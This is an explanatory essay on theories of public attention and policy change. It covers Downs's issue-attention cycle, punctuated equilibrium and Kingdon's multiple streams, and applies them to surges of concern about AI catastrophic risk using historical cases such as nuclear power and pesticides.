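# Four theories of public attention and policy change, tested on the AI risk surges of 2014–2015, 2023 and 2025

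## What does the attention-cycle account say about AI risk?

AI risk is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, including the loss of human control over AI systems or human extinction. The claim does not cover other harms from AI, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and faked videos, which people can worry about without accepting it. Attention to AI risk rose rapidly in 2014–2015, in 2023 and in 2025. Each of these rises is a surge, and the peak of a surge is its highest point on a stated measure, such as news stories, web searches or legislative hearings. The measures can peak at different times, so news coverage may fall while legislative hearings are still increasing.

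Attention is the share of limited time and space that people, news organizations or officials give to a subject. An agenda is the set of problems that a public or a government is seriously attending to. Policy change is a change in what a government does, such as a law, a rule, a budget or a new agency. A problem can get a lot of attention and reach the agenda without changing policy. Four theories offer explanations of when this happens. The oldest, the issue-attention cycle, explains why public alarm fades. Punctuated equilibrium describes policies that stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. The multiple streams framework describes short periods when a proposal, a recognized problem and favorable politics come together. The public arenas model describes how problems compete for limited space in places such as newspapers, courts and legislatures.

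The American economist Anthony Downs introduced the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay he wrote soon after concern about pollution swept the United States. Downs noticed that public attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself. He concluded that the public's sense of a domestic "crisis" usually depends less on real conditions than on a regular pattern of rising interest followed by boredom. The pattern has five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

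### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but most of the public has not noticed. Downs says conditions are usually far worse at this stage than by the time the public takes an interest, and he gives racism, poverty and malnutrition in America as examples. AI risk doesn't fit this pattern, because no catastrophe was under way while only specialists worried, and the danger, if real, grows as AI systems become more capable. The public would then be noticing a problem that is getting worse rather than one that is already easing, as in Downs's account.

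The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, which often follows a dramatic run of events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. People become frightened of the problem but also confident that society can solve it, or do something effective about it, fairly soon. Downs attributes this confidence to an American habit of seeing obstacles to progress as lying outside the structure of society, so that enough effort would remove them without fundamental changes to society. Politicians come under strong pressure to claim that a solution exists.

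The public then realizes that solving the problem would take money and also sacrifices from large groups, perhaps including themselves. This is because the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit some people, often millions of them. Cars, for example, cause congestion and smog, but their owners value the mobility enough to keep paying for it. Downs acknowledged that technology can sometimes remove the damage with no sacrifice beyond higher spending, and he thought Americans began by assuming that nearly every problem had such a fix.

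Interest then declines, so gradually that Downs called the transition almost imperceptible. Some people get discouraged, others suppress thoughts of the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. Most feel some mixture of these. Meanwhile, another issue has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery and draws attention away because it is newer.

Downs did not separate two causes of that decline. Some people lose interest because they have learned what solving the problem would cost, while others turn to a newer story and need not have learned anything about the problem. A fall in news coverage fits both causes, which makes the account hard to test. An analyst who treats every fall in attention as proof that the public has seen the cost can explain any fall. Evidence for the distinctive part of the theory has to show that the public, or those who speak to it, discovered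 the cost before interest declined.

The post-problem stage, the last of the five, is a prolonged limbo of lesser attention and occasional revivals.

### Which problems go through the cycle

Downs thought that only some major problems go through this cycle. Those that do generally have three characteristics to some degree, and AI risk fits some of them better than others.

In Downs's account, most people must suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. His examples included poverty, crime and unemployment, which hurt millions of Americans but usually less than 15 percent of the population, too few to hold everyone else's attention. Taken literally, this condition does not fit AI risk, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims, and one that did happen might spare nobody. The mechanism behind it still applies fully, because direct experience holds people's attention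 and nobody has direct experience of this danger. AI risk even lacks a suffering minority like the people who live with poverty or bad schools and have reason to keep complaining after news coverage fades.

The suffering must also come from social arrangements that bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. AI risk fits this condition closely, because the development that might end in catastrophe also produces useful services, profits and salaries, and governments want it for economic and military advantage. In Downs's typical case, however, one group benefits at another's expense, as when middle-class white suburbs kept out poor and black families and valued the separation. Those who gain from AI would be among the victims of a catastrophe, so they would mostly be weighing present benefits against a possible later loss of their own. If they believe in that loss,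 they could be more willing to give up benefits for safety than suburban homeowners were for integration.

Finally, the problem must lack intrinsically exciting qualities, or have lost them. Downs observed that the public cared about the causes of the riots while television showed riots every night, and cared much less once the pictures stopped. His reason, quoted in Simonpoli's (2023) student guide to the cycle, was that people consume news largely as entertainment, so a problem has to stay dramatic to hold their attention. This condition is the hardest of the three to judge for AI risk. Human extinction is a dramatic subject, but there is no footage of it, so coverage relies on warnings, predictions, demonstrations and product launches. Warnings lose force with repetition, but a new and more capable system can make the subject exciting again. In 1972, no one had much reason to consider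 a problem that could keep becoming novel in this way.

### What outlasts the peak

Downs argued that public attention can have effects that outlast it, though people often summarize him as saying that attention fades and nothing happens. In the post-problem stage, he wrote, the institutions, programs and policies that government may have created while interest was high "almost always persist and often have some impact". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up early in President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. Poverty had faded as a central issue by 1972, but the office still existed and many of its programs had achieved significant success, with far less money than it would take to reduce poverty decisively.

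Downs also argued that a problem in this stage may occasionally recapture public interest, or that parts of it may become attached to a more prominent problem. He added that problems that have been through the cycle receive, on average, more attention and public effort than those the public has yet to discover, so attention should settle at a higher level after a peak than before it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who developed punctuated equilibrium theory, later based a revision of Downs on the lasting effects of surges in attention.

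Downs based all this on his own observation, without counting anything. The political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985) did the counting in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They used the US government's official manual to record every organizational change in the federal government from March 1933 to July 1982, 2,071 in all. They chose organizations because creating or closing one takes an explicit act, often a law, while a budget can grow with nobody paying attention. They conceded that the measure is imperfect, because a reorganization can have no real effect, and the Army Corps of Engineers had changed its whole approach to the environment with hardly any change in its structure.

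Each event was an initiation, a succession or a termination. In an initiation, a new organization is created. In a succession, one or more new organizations replace an old one and deal with similar problems or serve similar people. In a termination, government abolishes an organization without replacing it. Peters and Hogwood called the remaining possibility maintenance, in which an organization continues the same task, through inertia or because someone decided to keep it. Maintenance produces no event, so organizations that simply survive don't appear in a count of changes.

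Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. The 1970s accounted for 67 percent of all environmental activity, while the busiest decade for natural resources accounted for only 29 percent. Natural resources had also had an earlier high point in the 1930s. Public works, agriculture and commerce were busiest under the New Deal, and welfare and transportation in the 1960s. After a burst of initiations, successions made up a much larger share of activity. In commerce they rose from 38 percent of events in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s, as officials reworked what had been built in a hurry under the New Deal.

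The environment was Downs's own example, but the data on it are less helpful than the 67 percent figure suggests. That figure is based on 22 of 33 events. The peak also falls in the final period covered, so the study could not have shown a later decline in attention to the environment.

The claim that activity settles at a higher level after the peak can be tested only in areas with data from before and after it. In these areas, Peters and Hogwood found that activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They concluded that the cycle is asymmetric, with government activity falling from its high point but not returning to where it began. The evidence is weaker than this average suggests, because their "1930s" covers only about seven years and their "1970s" runs to the middle of 1982, which inflates later activity relative to earlier activity in any comparison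 by decade. Dividing their counts by the actual number of years gives the following results for the areas that peaked in the 1940s or the 1960s.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
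| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two. The largest rise, in defense, is from the peacetime 1930s to the Cold War, when the problem itself had grown. Peters and Hogwood recognized this difficulty and distinguished cycles that begin with an outside crisis, such as a war or an energy shortage, from those that begin with political priorities. They remarked that World War II could not be expected to fade because people tired of it. Welfare is the best support for Downs in the table, since no comparable outside event explains why activity stayed up.

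They also compared the organizational peaks with answers from 79 Gallup polls that asked about the most important problem facing the country. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade. In four, government activity peaked in the following decade. Government activity peaked first only in social welfare. Decades are a coarse unit for testing a theory about fleeting attention, but the order is what Downs would expect, with public alarm arriving before the new agencies or at about the same time.

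### When does the bill arrive?

The study's most useful objection is that Downs never made clear whether the public realizes the cost before or after government acts. Peters and Hogwood pointed out that the costs he described often become visible only once a law has passed and officials try to carry it out. By then, the surge of attention has produced programs and agencies that "will not automatically self-destruct".

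Suppose a legislature is considering strict limits on the training of powerful AI systems. If voters and lawmakers grasp the cost during the debate, the bill can die in committee, and the surge produces little more than speeches. If they grasp it two years after passage, an agency already has a statute, a budget and a staff. Opponents then have to repeal an existing law, and the choice is between keeping the policy (maintenance), replacing it (succession) and ending it (termination).

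The politics of that later choice are different too. Advocates must first persuade people that the problem is government's business at all, but that question is settled once a program exists. By then, the agency has reasons to defend or reshape its work, its professional staff want to keep control over how they do it, and the groups it serves may have a legal right to be consulted. Peters and Hogwood expected termination to be most likely where the cost of carrying out a policy had become a worry, and succession to be most likely where people wanted to build on the early work or repair it. They noted that governments that do a great deal in a short time make mistakes and have to go back to fix them. An agency's replacement is therefore weak evidence that concern has ended.

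### Later tests

Later research suggests that the cycle describes many issues but is hardly a law. Michael Howlett examined attention to nuclear energy and acid rain in Canada between 1977 and 1992 and found little support for either Downs or punctuated equilibrium. *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited* (Soroka 1999) replied that Howlett's tests had major flaws in their data, statistics and reading of the theories, and that the theories themselves had empirical problems. *The Nature of Legislative Representation in Canada, Part 1* (Dyck, Blidook and Soroka 2005) used a larger body of material, about 19,000 oral questions put to ministers in the Canadian House of Commons from 1988 to 1999. It took Downs to imply large jumps upward in attention and only small steps down, and found evidence for both that pattern and punctuated equilibrium. Opposition parties ask most of these questions, which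 the paper describes as two steps removed from policy. The study tested how attention rises and falls, not whether anyone had noticed a cost.

Studies of news coverage have had to modify the five stages. *Constructing climate change*, an analysis of ten years of reporting in five national US newspapers, found three phases, which differed in whom reporters quoted and how they framed the story. Plant biotechnology is a closer comparison for AI risk because it is also a new technology with disputed dangers. Nisbet and Huge (2006) studied 25 years of coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* to explain why it remained less controversial in the United States than in the rest of the world. They considered, among other factors, which type of journalist covered the story and how much attention it received on the opinion pages. The same technology can alarm people in one country and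 leave those in another fairly calm, so alarmed discovery has to be explained case by case.

Some issues hold public attention longer than Downs's cycle predicts, and *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around?* uses gun control as an example. It accepts that attention to many issues surges after a catastrophe or a worrying statistic and then collapses, but it gives different causes from Downs's: the problem subsides, people forget, or policymakers respond superficially. The last cause matters for any surge that ends in a summit or a new committee, because people may lose interest when they think someone is now dealing with the problem, rather than because they despair at the cost of solving it, as in Downs's account.

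Whether public concern about the environment faded after 1972 depends on the measure. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of a decade of polls published in *Resources*, reported that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named as the country's biggest, but support for environmental protection had held up. Downs was right about the ranking, but it was a poor measure of what people wanted from government.

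### The cycle applied to AI risk

In its strongest form, Downs's account makes AI risk a nearly ideal candidate for the attention cycle. No one has suffered the harm, so daily life doesn't remind the public of it. The activity that creates the danger is profitable, and users like its products. A surge of attention should therefore begin with fear and a belief that an easy remedy is near, such as a technical fix, a promise from the developers or a new safety body. Then the public learns that stronger remedies would involve delaying or giving up systems people want, writing off investments, and perhaps letting a rival country go first. Attention can fall even while people still believe in the risk, because they decide that addressing it would require too much sacrifice, or find it too frightening or too familiar to think about. The impulse to suppress the thought should be stronger for human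 extinction than it was for smog.

If this reading is right, arguments about what people would give up by restraining AI should spread before interest drops. Policies adopted near the peak should require little of most people, while proposals that require large sacrifices should stall, or pass and then run into trouble once people see what they are giving up. Most bodies created at the peak should survive, either themselves or through successors, but with far fewer resources than the problem requires. Attention should then settle above its old level, and parts of the issue should reappear in other debates about AI, such as those over jobs or children, when those debates have the public's attention.

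Three surges in little more than a decade are awkward for the attention-cycle account. Downs expected interest to revive at times in the post-problem stage, but he expected these revivals to be brief and at a lower level of attention, so surges that kept growing would fit his account poorly. A defender can answer that expert alarm belongs to the pre-problem stage, so an early surge confined to scientists, executives and technology reporters would not count as a turn of the cycle. Whether that answer holds depends on how far the alarm of 2014–2015 spread beyond those groups. A costly restriction on AI developers that passed while the public was paying attention to other issues would be harder to reconcile with the theory, unless an agency created during an earlier peak had pushed for it.

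## How does punctuated equilibrium explain long stability and sudden change?

Baumgartner and Jones wanted to explain both the long stability of government policy and its sudden changes, whereas Downs had tried to explain why the public loses interest in a problem. Political scientists had mostly studied one or the other. Those who looked at budgets and agencies found small yearly adjustments, while those who looked at new laws found upheavals. Baumgartner and Jones argued that the same causes produce both stability and sudden change. They took the name punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, where it is the theory that species hardly change for long periods and then change quickly.

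The main account is in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, a 1993 book that Jones and Baumgartner (2010) later expanded. In their original proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) planned to follow eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse. Unlike Downs, they had evidence they could count, and for each issue they would compare news coverage and congressional records with what the government did.

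### Attention is scarce inside government too

The theory starts from bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people decide with limited time, knowledge and attention. A person can think hard about only one thing at a time, and a president or a legislature can manage only a few. Governments cope by dividing up the work. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) describe thousands of issues being handled at once, each by its own community of officials, committee members and interest groups, which they call a subsystem. Only a few issues at a time reach the president and Congress as a whole, where large changes tend to happen.

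Attention is also limited within a single issue. Baumgartner and Jones point out in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that when Congress debated permanent normal trade relations with China in 2000, the arguments ranged over labor standards, the environment, human rights, abortion and nuclear proliferation. Most people cannot weigh that many considerations together, so they judge by one or two. They can then switch sides when their attention shifts to a different consideration, even if they have not changed their mind about any of them.

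A legislator might score a new technology at +5 for its economic benefits and −8 for its dangers. If she gives nine-tenths of her attention to the benefits, her overall score is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.7, and she supports the technology. If a scandal makes her divide her attention equally, her overall score falls to 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 8 = −1.5, and she opposes it, even though her views of the benefits and the dangers haven't changed.

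### How a monopoly keeps policy stable

A policy monopoly is a small set of actors who control decisions on an issue through institutions, such as an agency and a committee that together have sole charge of it. The monopoly is protected by a policy image, which is how people commonly understand the issue, including both its facts and its emotional tone. Jones and Baumgartner observe that the best images tie a policy to a value that no serious politician can oppose, such as progress, economic growth or independence from foreign powers. People outside the monopoly then support the policy or ignore it, and either response suits the insiders.

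Every interest group would like such a monopoly because it avoids constant conflict. Experts get one by persuading outsiders that the questions are too technical for them, or that the decisions have few social effects. Bankers, doctors and generals all argue this way. Paul Cairney's *Understanding Public Policy* (2011) adds that insiders may present the main problem as already solved, with only the details of implementation left to settle. Such details seldom interest reporters or voters.

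Within a monopoly, policy changes in small steps because of negative feedback, in which a push in one direction provokes a push back, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. A group that wants a big change finds the committee hostile, the agency dismissive and journalists uninterested, and eventually gives up. Jones and Baumgartner deny that this stability is a fair balance among competing interests, though it can look like one from outside. Waves of enthusiasm often create these arrangements when there is no serious opposition, and the stability lasts only as long as the institutions and the image do.

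### How a monopoly collapses

People who keep losing inside a monopoly have a reason to look for help elsewhere. They can promote a different image of the issue and take it to another venue, meaning an institution with authority to decide it. In the United States, that might be a rival congressional committee, a court or a state legislature. State legislatures have since become important venues for AI. Several institutions often have a plausible claim to the same subject, so a defeat in one need not be final.

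Image and venue then reinforce each other. A new image gives institutions that had no interest in the subject a reason to claim authority over it. Their hearings and rulings spread the new image, which draws in more institutions. This is positive feedback, in which each change makes the next more likely. In a 1991 article, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, Baumgartner and Jones called the result "subsystem collapse", in which interests that do not generally support the industry gain a critical role in making policy for it.

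Expectations speed up the process. Lobbyists and politicians avoid spending effort on hopeless causes, so they watch one another for signs that a cause has become winnable. A proposal can therefore go from hopeless to likely while hardly anyone's preferences change. Baumgartner and Jones argue that a shocking event can matter even if it changes few minds about how serious a problem is, because each participant now expects the others to act. They give the example of the high-school shootings in Littleton, Colorado, which energized one side of the gun control debate and silenced the other.

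The federal government did fairly little about crime before the 1960s. Newspaper coverage, public concern and congressional hearings then all rose at about the same time, as riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three rises was the primary cause. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together, and crime policy returned to its subsystem.

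This is a single case, and it was chosen after its outcome was known. Still, it suggests that in the AI surges, a jump in news coverage alone should change little, but a large change should be more likely when coverage, public concern and hearings rise together.

Baumgartner and colleagues treat a place on the national agenda as necessary for major change but not sufficient, because opponents often weaken a reform before it passes. Widening a fight can also backfire. They cite Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration policy in Europe, where supporters of immigrants' rights won cases in national courts and their opponents then weakened those victories by appealing to the European Union.

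### The rise and fall of the nuclear monopoly

Civilian nuclear power in the United States is Baumgartner and Jones's most detailed example. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from using the technology commercially, and a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the result "a virtual government monopoly". The Atomic Energy Commission ran the program, and a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw it in Congress. According to *Power Magazine*, the Senate gave three of the committee's members seats on its appropriations committee for all atomic matters in 1951, though the House made no similar arrangement. The three members could therefore influence the program's budget as well as oversee it.

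President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in 1953, and a new Atomic Energy Act opened the field to private companies in 1954. A Department of Energy history dates a five-year nuclear power program to the same year. According to Baumgartner and Jones, Americans believed by 1955 that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter". They also associated it with jobs, cleaner air and less need for imported oil. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for safety too, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission historians found that it gave most of its attention and resources to developing weapons and promoting commercial nuclear power. Once the government had made the main decision, the public and the press turned to other things and left the details to the Commission, the industry and a few committees.

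In the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists began to object that the plants were unsafe. The scientists' objections were especially damaging because the monopoly depended on deference to experts, who now disagreed in public. Critics could also make their case at public hearings on reactor licenses. By the 1970s, Cairney reports, negative articles were starting to outnumber positive ones.

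More institutions then became involved. More congressional committees took up nuclear power, and they became more critical of it. Courts applied the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to licensing decisions that the Atomic Energy Commission had already made. State and local governments used planning laws to delay construction. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over its responsibility for safety. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant entrenched the public's image of nuclear power as dangerous.

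Cairney gives 1977 as the last year in which anyone commissioned a new plant before a decades-long halt. The Three Mile Island accident, which many people associate with the industry's decline, happened two years later. It could confirm the new image, but it came too late to have caused the collapse.

Cost is a more serious rival explanation. *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*, an article in *Resources*, reported that the nuclear share of new generating commitments fell from more than 50 percent in 1967 to around 15 percent in the first nine months of 1969, because construction was taking longer and costing more. Congress had not yet passed the environmental law that the courts later used against the industry. Orders recovered in the early 1970s, so this slump did not end the expansion, but it shows that power companies would abandon reactors for commercial reasons even without intervention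 from new venues. In the 1970s the two explanations become hard to separate, because lawsuits and stricter rules caused delays that raised costs.

### Enthusiasm builds institutions and criticism breaks them

The nuclear story includes both kinds of mobilization that Baumgartner and Jones describe. In a Downsian mobilization, a wave of enthusiasm leads a government to set up new institutions to pursue a promising solution, usually with little opposition. Interest then fades, and specialists run the institutions with little scrutiny. In a Schattschneider mobilization, a wave of criticism brings outsiders into the conflict and breaks up existing institutions. It is named after E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist who argued in 1960 that the losing side in a conflict has a reason to widen it.

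Downs wrote mainly about the public's loss of interest. For Baumgartner and Jones, the main result is the institutions that survive it. The loss of interest helps these institutions because it leaves the people in charge alone. Cairney notes that the public took about twenty years to realize the cost of nuclear power, and by then the policy was too far advanced to reverse easily.

Pesticides followed a similar course. After the Second World War, Americans expected chemicals to wipe out harmful insects and end hunger, and they left pesticide policy to the chemical industry, the Department of Agriculture and the agriculture committees in Congress. Two large campaigns to eradicate insects failed badly in 1957, and in 1959 the Food and Drug Administration banned the sale of a crop tainted with pesticide residue. Critics still needed about ten years to break up this arrangement, which lasted much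 longer than the few years of enthusiasm that had produced it.

A new institution's original mandate therefore matters a great deal. Baumgartner and Jones point out that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Small Business Administration look at the same issue differently because they have different purposes and need different information. If a government responded to alarm about AI by creating one body both to promote the technology and to keep it safe, that body could repeat the experience of the Atomic Energy Commission. The alarm would have produced an institution, as Downs expected, but one that might make later safety rules harder to pass.

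### Do governments really change policy in bursts?

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) examines the size of thousands of policy changes together instead of telling the stories of individual cases. This approach answered a possible objection to Baumgartner and Jones's earlier work, that they may have found dramatic change because they chose dramatic cases.

They argue that governments process information disproportionately, meaning that officials ignore most warnings and then overreact to a few. Their example is the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. A Red Cross study, soldiers' reports and letters from relatives to members of Congress had all pointed to a problem. Officials discounted them until photographs appeared on television in 2004, and then the subject dominated Congress and the news for days.

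If officials instead gave each warning its due weight, the sizes of policy changes should form a normal distribution, a bell curve with many middling values and very few extreme ones. This is because of the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many unrelated influences tends toward a bell curve even if the individual influences do not. Jones and Baumgartner tested this in a simulation. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five indicators, distorted them so that none followed a bell curve, and added them up with equal weights. The totals were close to normally distributed. They then gave one indicator a weight of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each, to imitate a government fixated on a single warning. The resulting distribution had far more extreme values.

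Fixation alone does not produce that result. Jones and Baumgartner acknowledge that the outcome would have been closer to a normal distribution if the favored indicator had been normally distributed. The simulation shows that a government that attends to one indicator passes on any jumps in it, while attending to many indicators smooths the jumps out.

Institutions add friction, which is the difficulty of getting enough people to agree. A federal law needs majorities in both houses of Congress, often a supermajority in the Senate, then acceptance by the president and, over time, the courts. Friction doesn't prevent all change, as gridlock does, but holds policy in place until the pressure is great enough, and then a lot changes at once, as in an earthquake.

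The usual statistic for this pattern is kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the fourth central moment is the average fourth power of that distance. The fourth power makes extreme values count for much more than moderate ones.

Suppose a budget does not change for nine years and rises by 10 in the tenth. The mean change is 1, so nine years lie 1 below the mean and one year lies 9 above it. The variance is (9 × 1 + 81) / 10 = 9, and the fourth central moment is (9 × 1 + 6,561) / 10 = 657. Kurtosis is 657 / 9², or about 8.1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. If the budget instead rises by 2 in five of the years and does not change in the other five, the total is the same, but every year lies 1 from the mean and kurtosis is 1. In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, the budget changes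 of a government fixated on one indicator had a kurtosis of 5.65.

A distribution with high kurtosis has a tall, narrow peak and fat tails. In policy, that means many tiny changes, some enormous ones and few in between.

US federal spending shows this pattern of long stability and sudden change. Baumgartner and colleagues took 60 categories of federal spending from fiscal year 1947 to 2003, adjusted them for inflation and calculated the percentage change in each category every year, which gave about 3,300 changes. Cairney reports that the most common change was a rise of around 4 percent. He would expect some 15 to 20 outliers if that many changes were normally distributed, but there were 75 increases of more than 160 percent alone.

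Percentages can mislead here, because a small program can triple without costing much. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore also used absolute changes and logarithms, and the distribution still had fat tails. Other researchers found the same pattern in the budgets of American states, localities and Texas school districts. Cairney cites a 2009 comparison by Jones and colleagues that found it in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark, so it is not unique to America's separation of powers.

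Friction should also make the later stages of policymaking more uneven than the early ones, since holding a hearing takes less agreement than passing a law. As expected, congressional hearings, newspaper coverage and bill introductions all have lower kurtosis than laws and budgets. This pattern is stronger evidence for the theory than fat tails alone, because many processes can produce fat tails, but the theory also predicts where they should be fattest. Research on the states also fits the theory, finding that budgets jump less where governors are stronger. But in Texas, the more bureaucratic school systems adjusted their spending better, perhaps because they were better at gathering information, which suggests that bureaucracy isn't the same as friction.

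The timing of major laws is evidence against the alternative explanation that elections cause most sudden change by replacing legislators. If they did, major laws should cluster in the first year of each two-year Congress. Jones and Baumgartner listed the 576 most significant laws passed between 1948 and 1998 and found 280 in first years and 296 in second years. This nearly even split does not prove that shifts of attention were responsible, because legislators may be slow or may hurry to finish before the next election.

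### Can the theory be tested on AI?

The most common complaint about punctuated equilibrium is that it cannot predict when anything will happen. Baumgartner and colleagues agree that the theory will not help anyone make specific predictions about a particular issue, though they expect a punctuation to be under way somewhere in government almost all the time. They also admit that the theory became vaguer as they made it more general. A geologist can defend earthquake science similarly, since knowing the distribution of earthquakes is useful even if nobody can predict when the next one will happen.

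That defense is more convincing for 3,300 budget changes than for three surges of concern about AI. The theory can explain both inaction after a surge, through friction, and a major new law, through positive feedback. A decade of yearly figures for one policy area also provides very little evidence, because the kurtosis of ten numbers can't exceed 8.1. It is also unclear how quickly a change must happen to count as "sudden". The surgeon general's report on smoking came out in 1964, but Cairney dates comprehensive tobacco control in the United States to the 2000s and warns against treating a punctuation as a single event.

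The mechanism is easier to test than the timing because it leaves evidence. A major change in AI policy should follow a change in how people describe AI and the arrival of institutions that had not dealt with it before. The theory would be in doubt if a major restriction passed while people still described AI the same way and the same few people were in charge, or if governments made regular, moderate adjustments as evidence of danger accumulated. The same is true if the bodies created at a peak in attention routinely disappeared once attention fell.

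The theory is also hard to apply to AI because AI is a new issue for government, and there may be no policy monopoly to break. No agency has controlled AI as the Atomic Energy Commission controlled reactors. Jones and Baumgartner recognize that sometimes no monopoly forms, especially on large problems where the political parties and major social groups disagree about solutions. A defender of the theory can reply that limited attention and friction produce bursts of change with or without a monopoly, as they do in budgets. The theory would then still explain the general pattern, but not who wins and why.

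Private companies, not only government agencies, can hold a policy monopoly. If AI companies decide for themselves which systems are safe to release, and officials defer to them because the subject is technical and AI stands for progress and national strength, the companies have both control over the decisions and an image that protects that control. Their monopoly would be weaker than the one over nuclear power, since no law keeps outsiders away. Warnings from AI researchers would then undermine the deference the companies rely on, as the doubts of nuclear scientists did to the nuclear monopoly in the late 1960s. But if the companies never had that deference, a surge of alarm is more likely to start a Downsian mobilization, and its most lasting product would be new institutions that specialists run after the public has stopped watching.

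## How does the multiple streams framework explain when a policy window opens and closes?

Baumgartner and Jones could explain why policy changes in bursts, but not when the next burst would come. The American political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he asked why the US government suddenly takes up a subject it has long ignored, and why it then considers some proposals and not others. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop in separate "streams". Policy can change when someone joins a proposal to a recognized problem under favorable politics, and the short period in which they can do this is called a policy window. Schiff has used the framework to study US strategy documents on AI, and Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh have used it to study large technology companies. Advocates of AI regulation also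 often talk of a "window".

### The garbage-can model

Kingdon adapted the garbage-can model, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 to describe decisions in universities and other complex organizations. Members of such organizations often don't know what they want, don't fully understand how the organization works, and take part in a decision only if they have time. *Reconciling Streams and Cycles* (Howlett, McConnell and Perl, 2013) describes four things that flow through the organization more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions when it has to decide something, such as whom to hire. The decision depends partly on which of these happen to be present at the same time.

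A solution may even arrive before its problem. Cohen, March and Olsen, for example, called a computer "an answer actively looking for a question". A manager may see the payroll as a problem only once a computer could run it.

Kingdon reduced the four streams to three and applied them to the US federal government, mainly to health and transportation. He drew on more than 240 interviews he held in the late 1970s with people involved in making policy. Mucciaroni explains in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process* that Kingdon saw a mix of order and chaos. In the metaphor, institutions and procedures are the can, and the problems, solutions and politics passing through it are the garbage.

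In the multiple streams framework, policymakers are short of time, often form their preferences late, and face ambiguity. *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) distinguishes ambiguity from uncertainty. More information can reduce uncertainty, but ambiguity remains because people can reasonably see the same facts in several ways. COVID-19, for example, was a question of public health, civil rights and the economy, and better data on infections could not settle which mattered most. An advocate can therefore change policy by shifting attention from one view to another, as Baumgartner and Jones also argued.

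### Problems, proposals and politics

In the problem stream, people come to see a condition they had put up with as a problem that government should address. Officials learn about conditions from indicators such as the crime rate, from feedback on existing programs, and from focusing events, which are sudden and visible, such as accidents. Someone still has to persuade them that the condition is a problem. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård calls people who do this "problem brokers", and they may have no particular solution to offer. Falling behind a competitor can also make a condition look like a problem, which helps those who present AI as a race between countries.

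*Towards understanding the drivers of policy change*, a study of tuberculosis policy in South Africa that uses Kingdon's framework, notes that the effects of focusing events soon pass unless there is firmer evidence of a problem. This is a difficulty for AI risk because, although there are plenty of measures of what AI systems can do, some officials see a rising score as danger and others see it as progress, whereas almost everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad.

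The policy stream consists of proposals and the specialists who work on them, such as civil servants, academics, legislative staff and researchers for interest groups. Kingdon compared it to the primeval soup in which life began. Specialists float, criticize and recombine ideas, most of which disappear. A proposal is more likely to survive if it is technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost, and stands some chance of winning over politicians. Even a good proposal usually needs a period of "softening up", in which its supporters get others used to it.

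Downs thought the public becomes enthusiastic before it learns what a solution would cost. In Kingdon's account, specialists discard many costly proposals before the public hears of them. A surge of attention may therefore produce cheap policies because only cheap ones were ready, even if the public would have accepted more expensive ones.

The politics stream includes election results, changes of personnel, campaigns by interest groups, and disputes between agencies over who is responsible for what. It also includes the national mood, which is public opinion as politicians perceive it. Polls are only indirect evidence of this mood, because politicians may misjudge what voters want or how much they care.

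### What opens a window

A window can open because problems or politics change, but not because someone has thought of a better proposal. A policy entrepreneur usually joins the streams, which Kingdon called coupling. Entrepreneurs invest time, money or reputation in a proposal and look for a chance to promote it. Guldbrandsson and Fossum, in *An exploration of the theoretical concepts policy windows and policy entrepreneurs*, list the three resources Kingdon thought entrepreneurs need: a claim to be heard, such as expertise or an official position; political connections or negotiating skill; and persistence, which he considered the most important.

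Policy entrepreneurs have limited power over events, and Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave. They may also be wrong about what would work, since they may have come across a proposal by chance or be promoting it to advance their careers.

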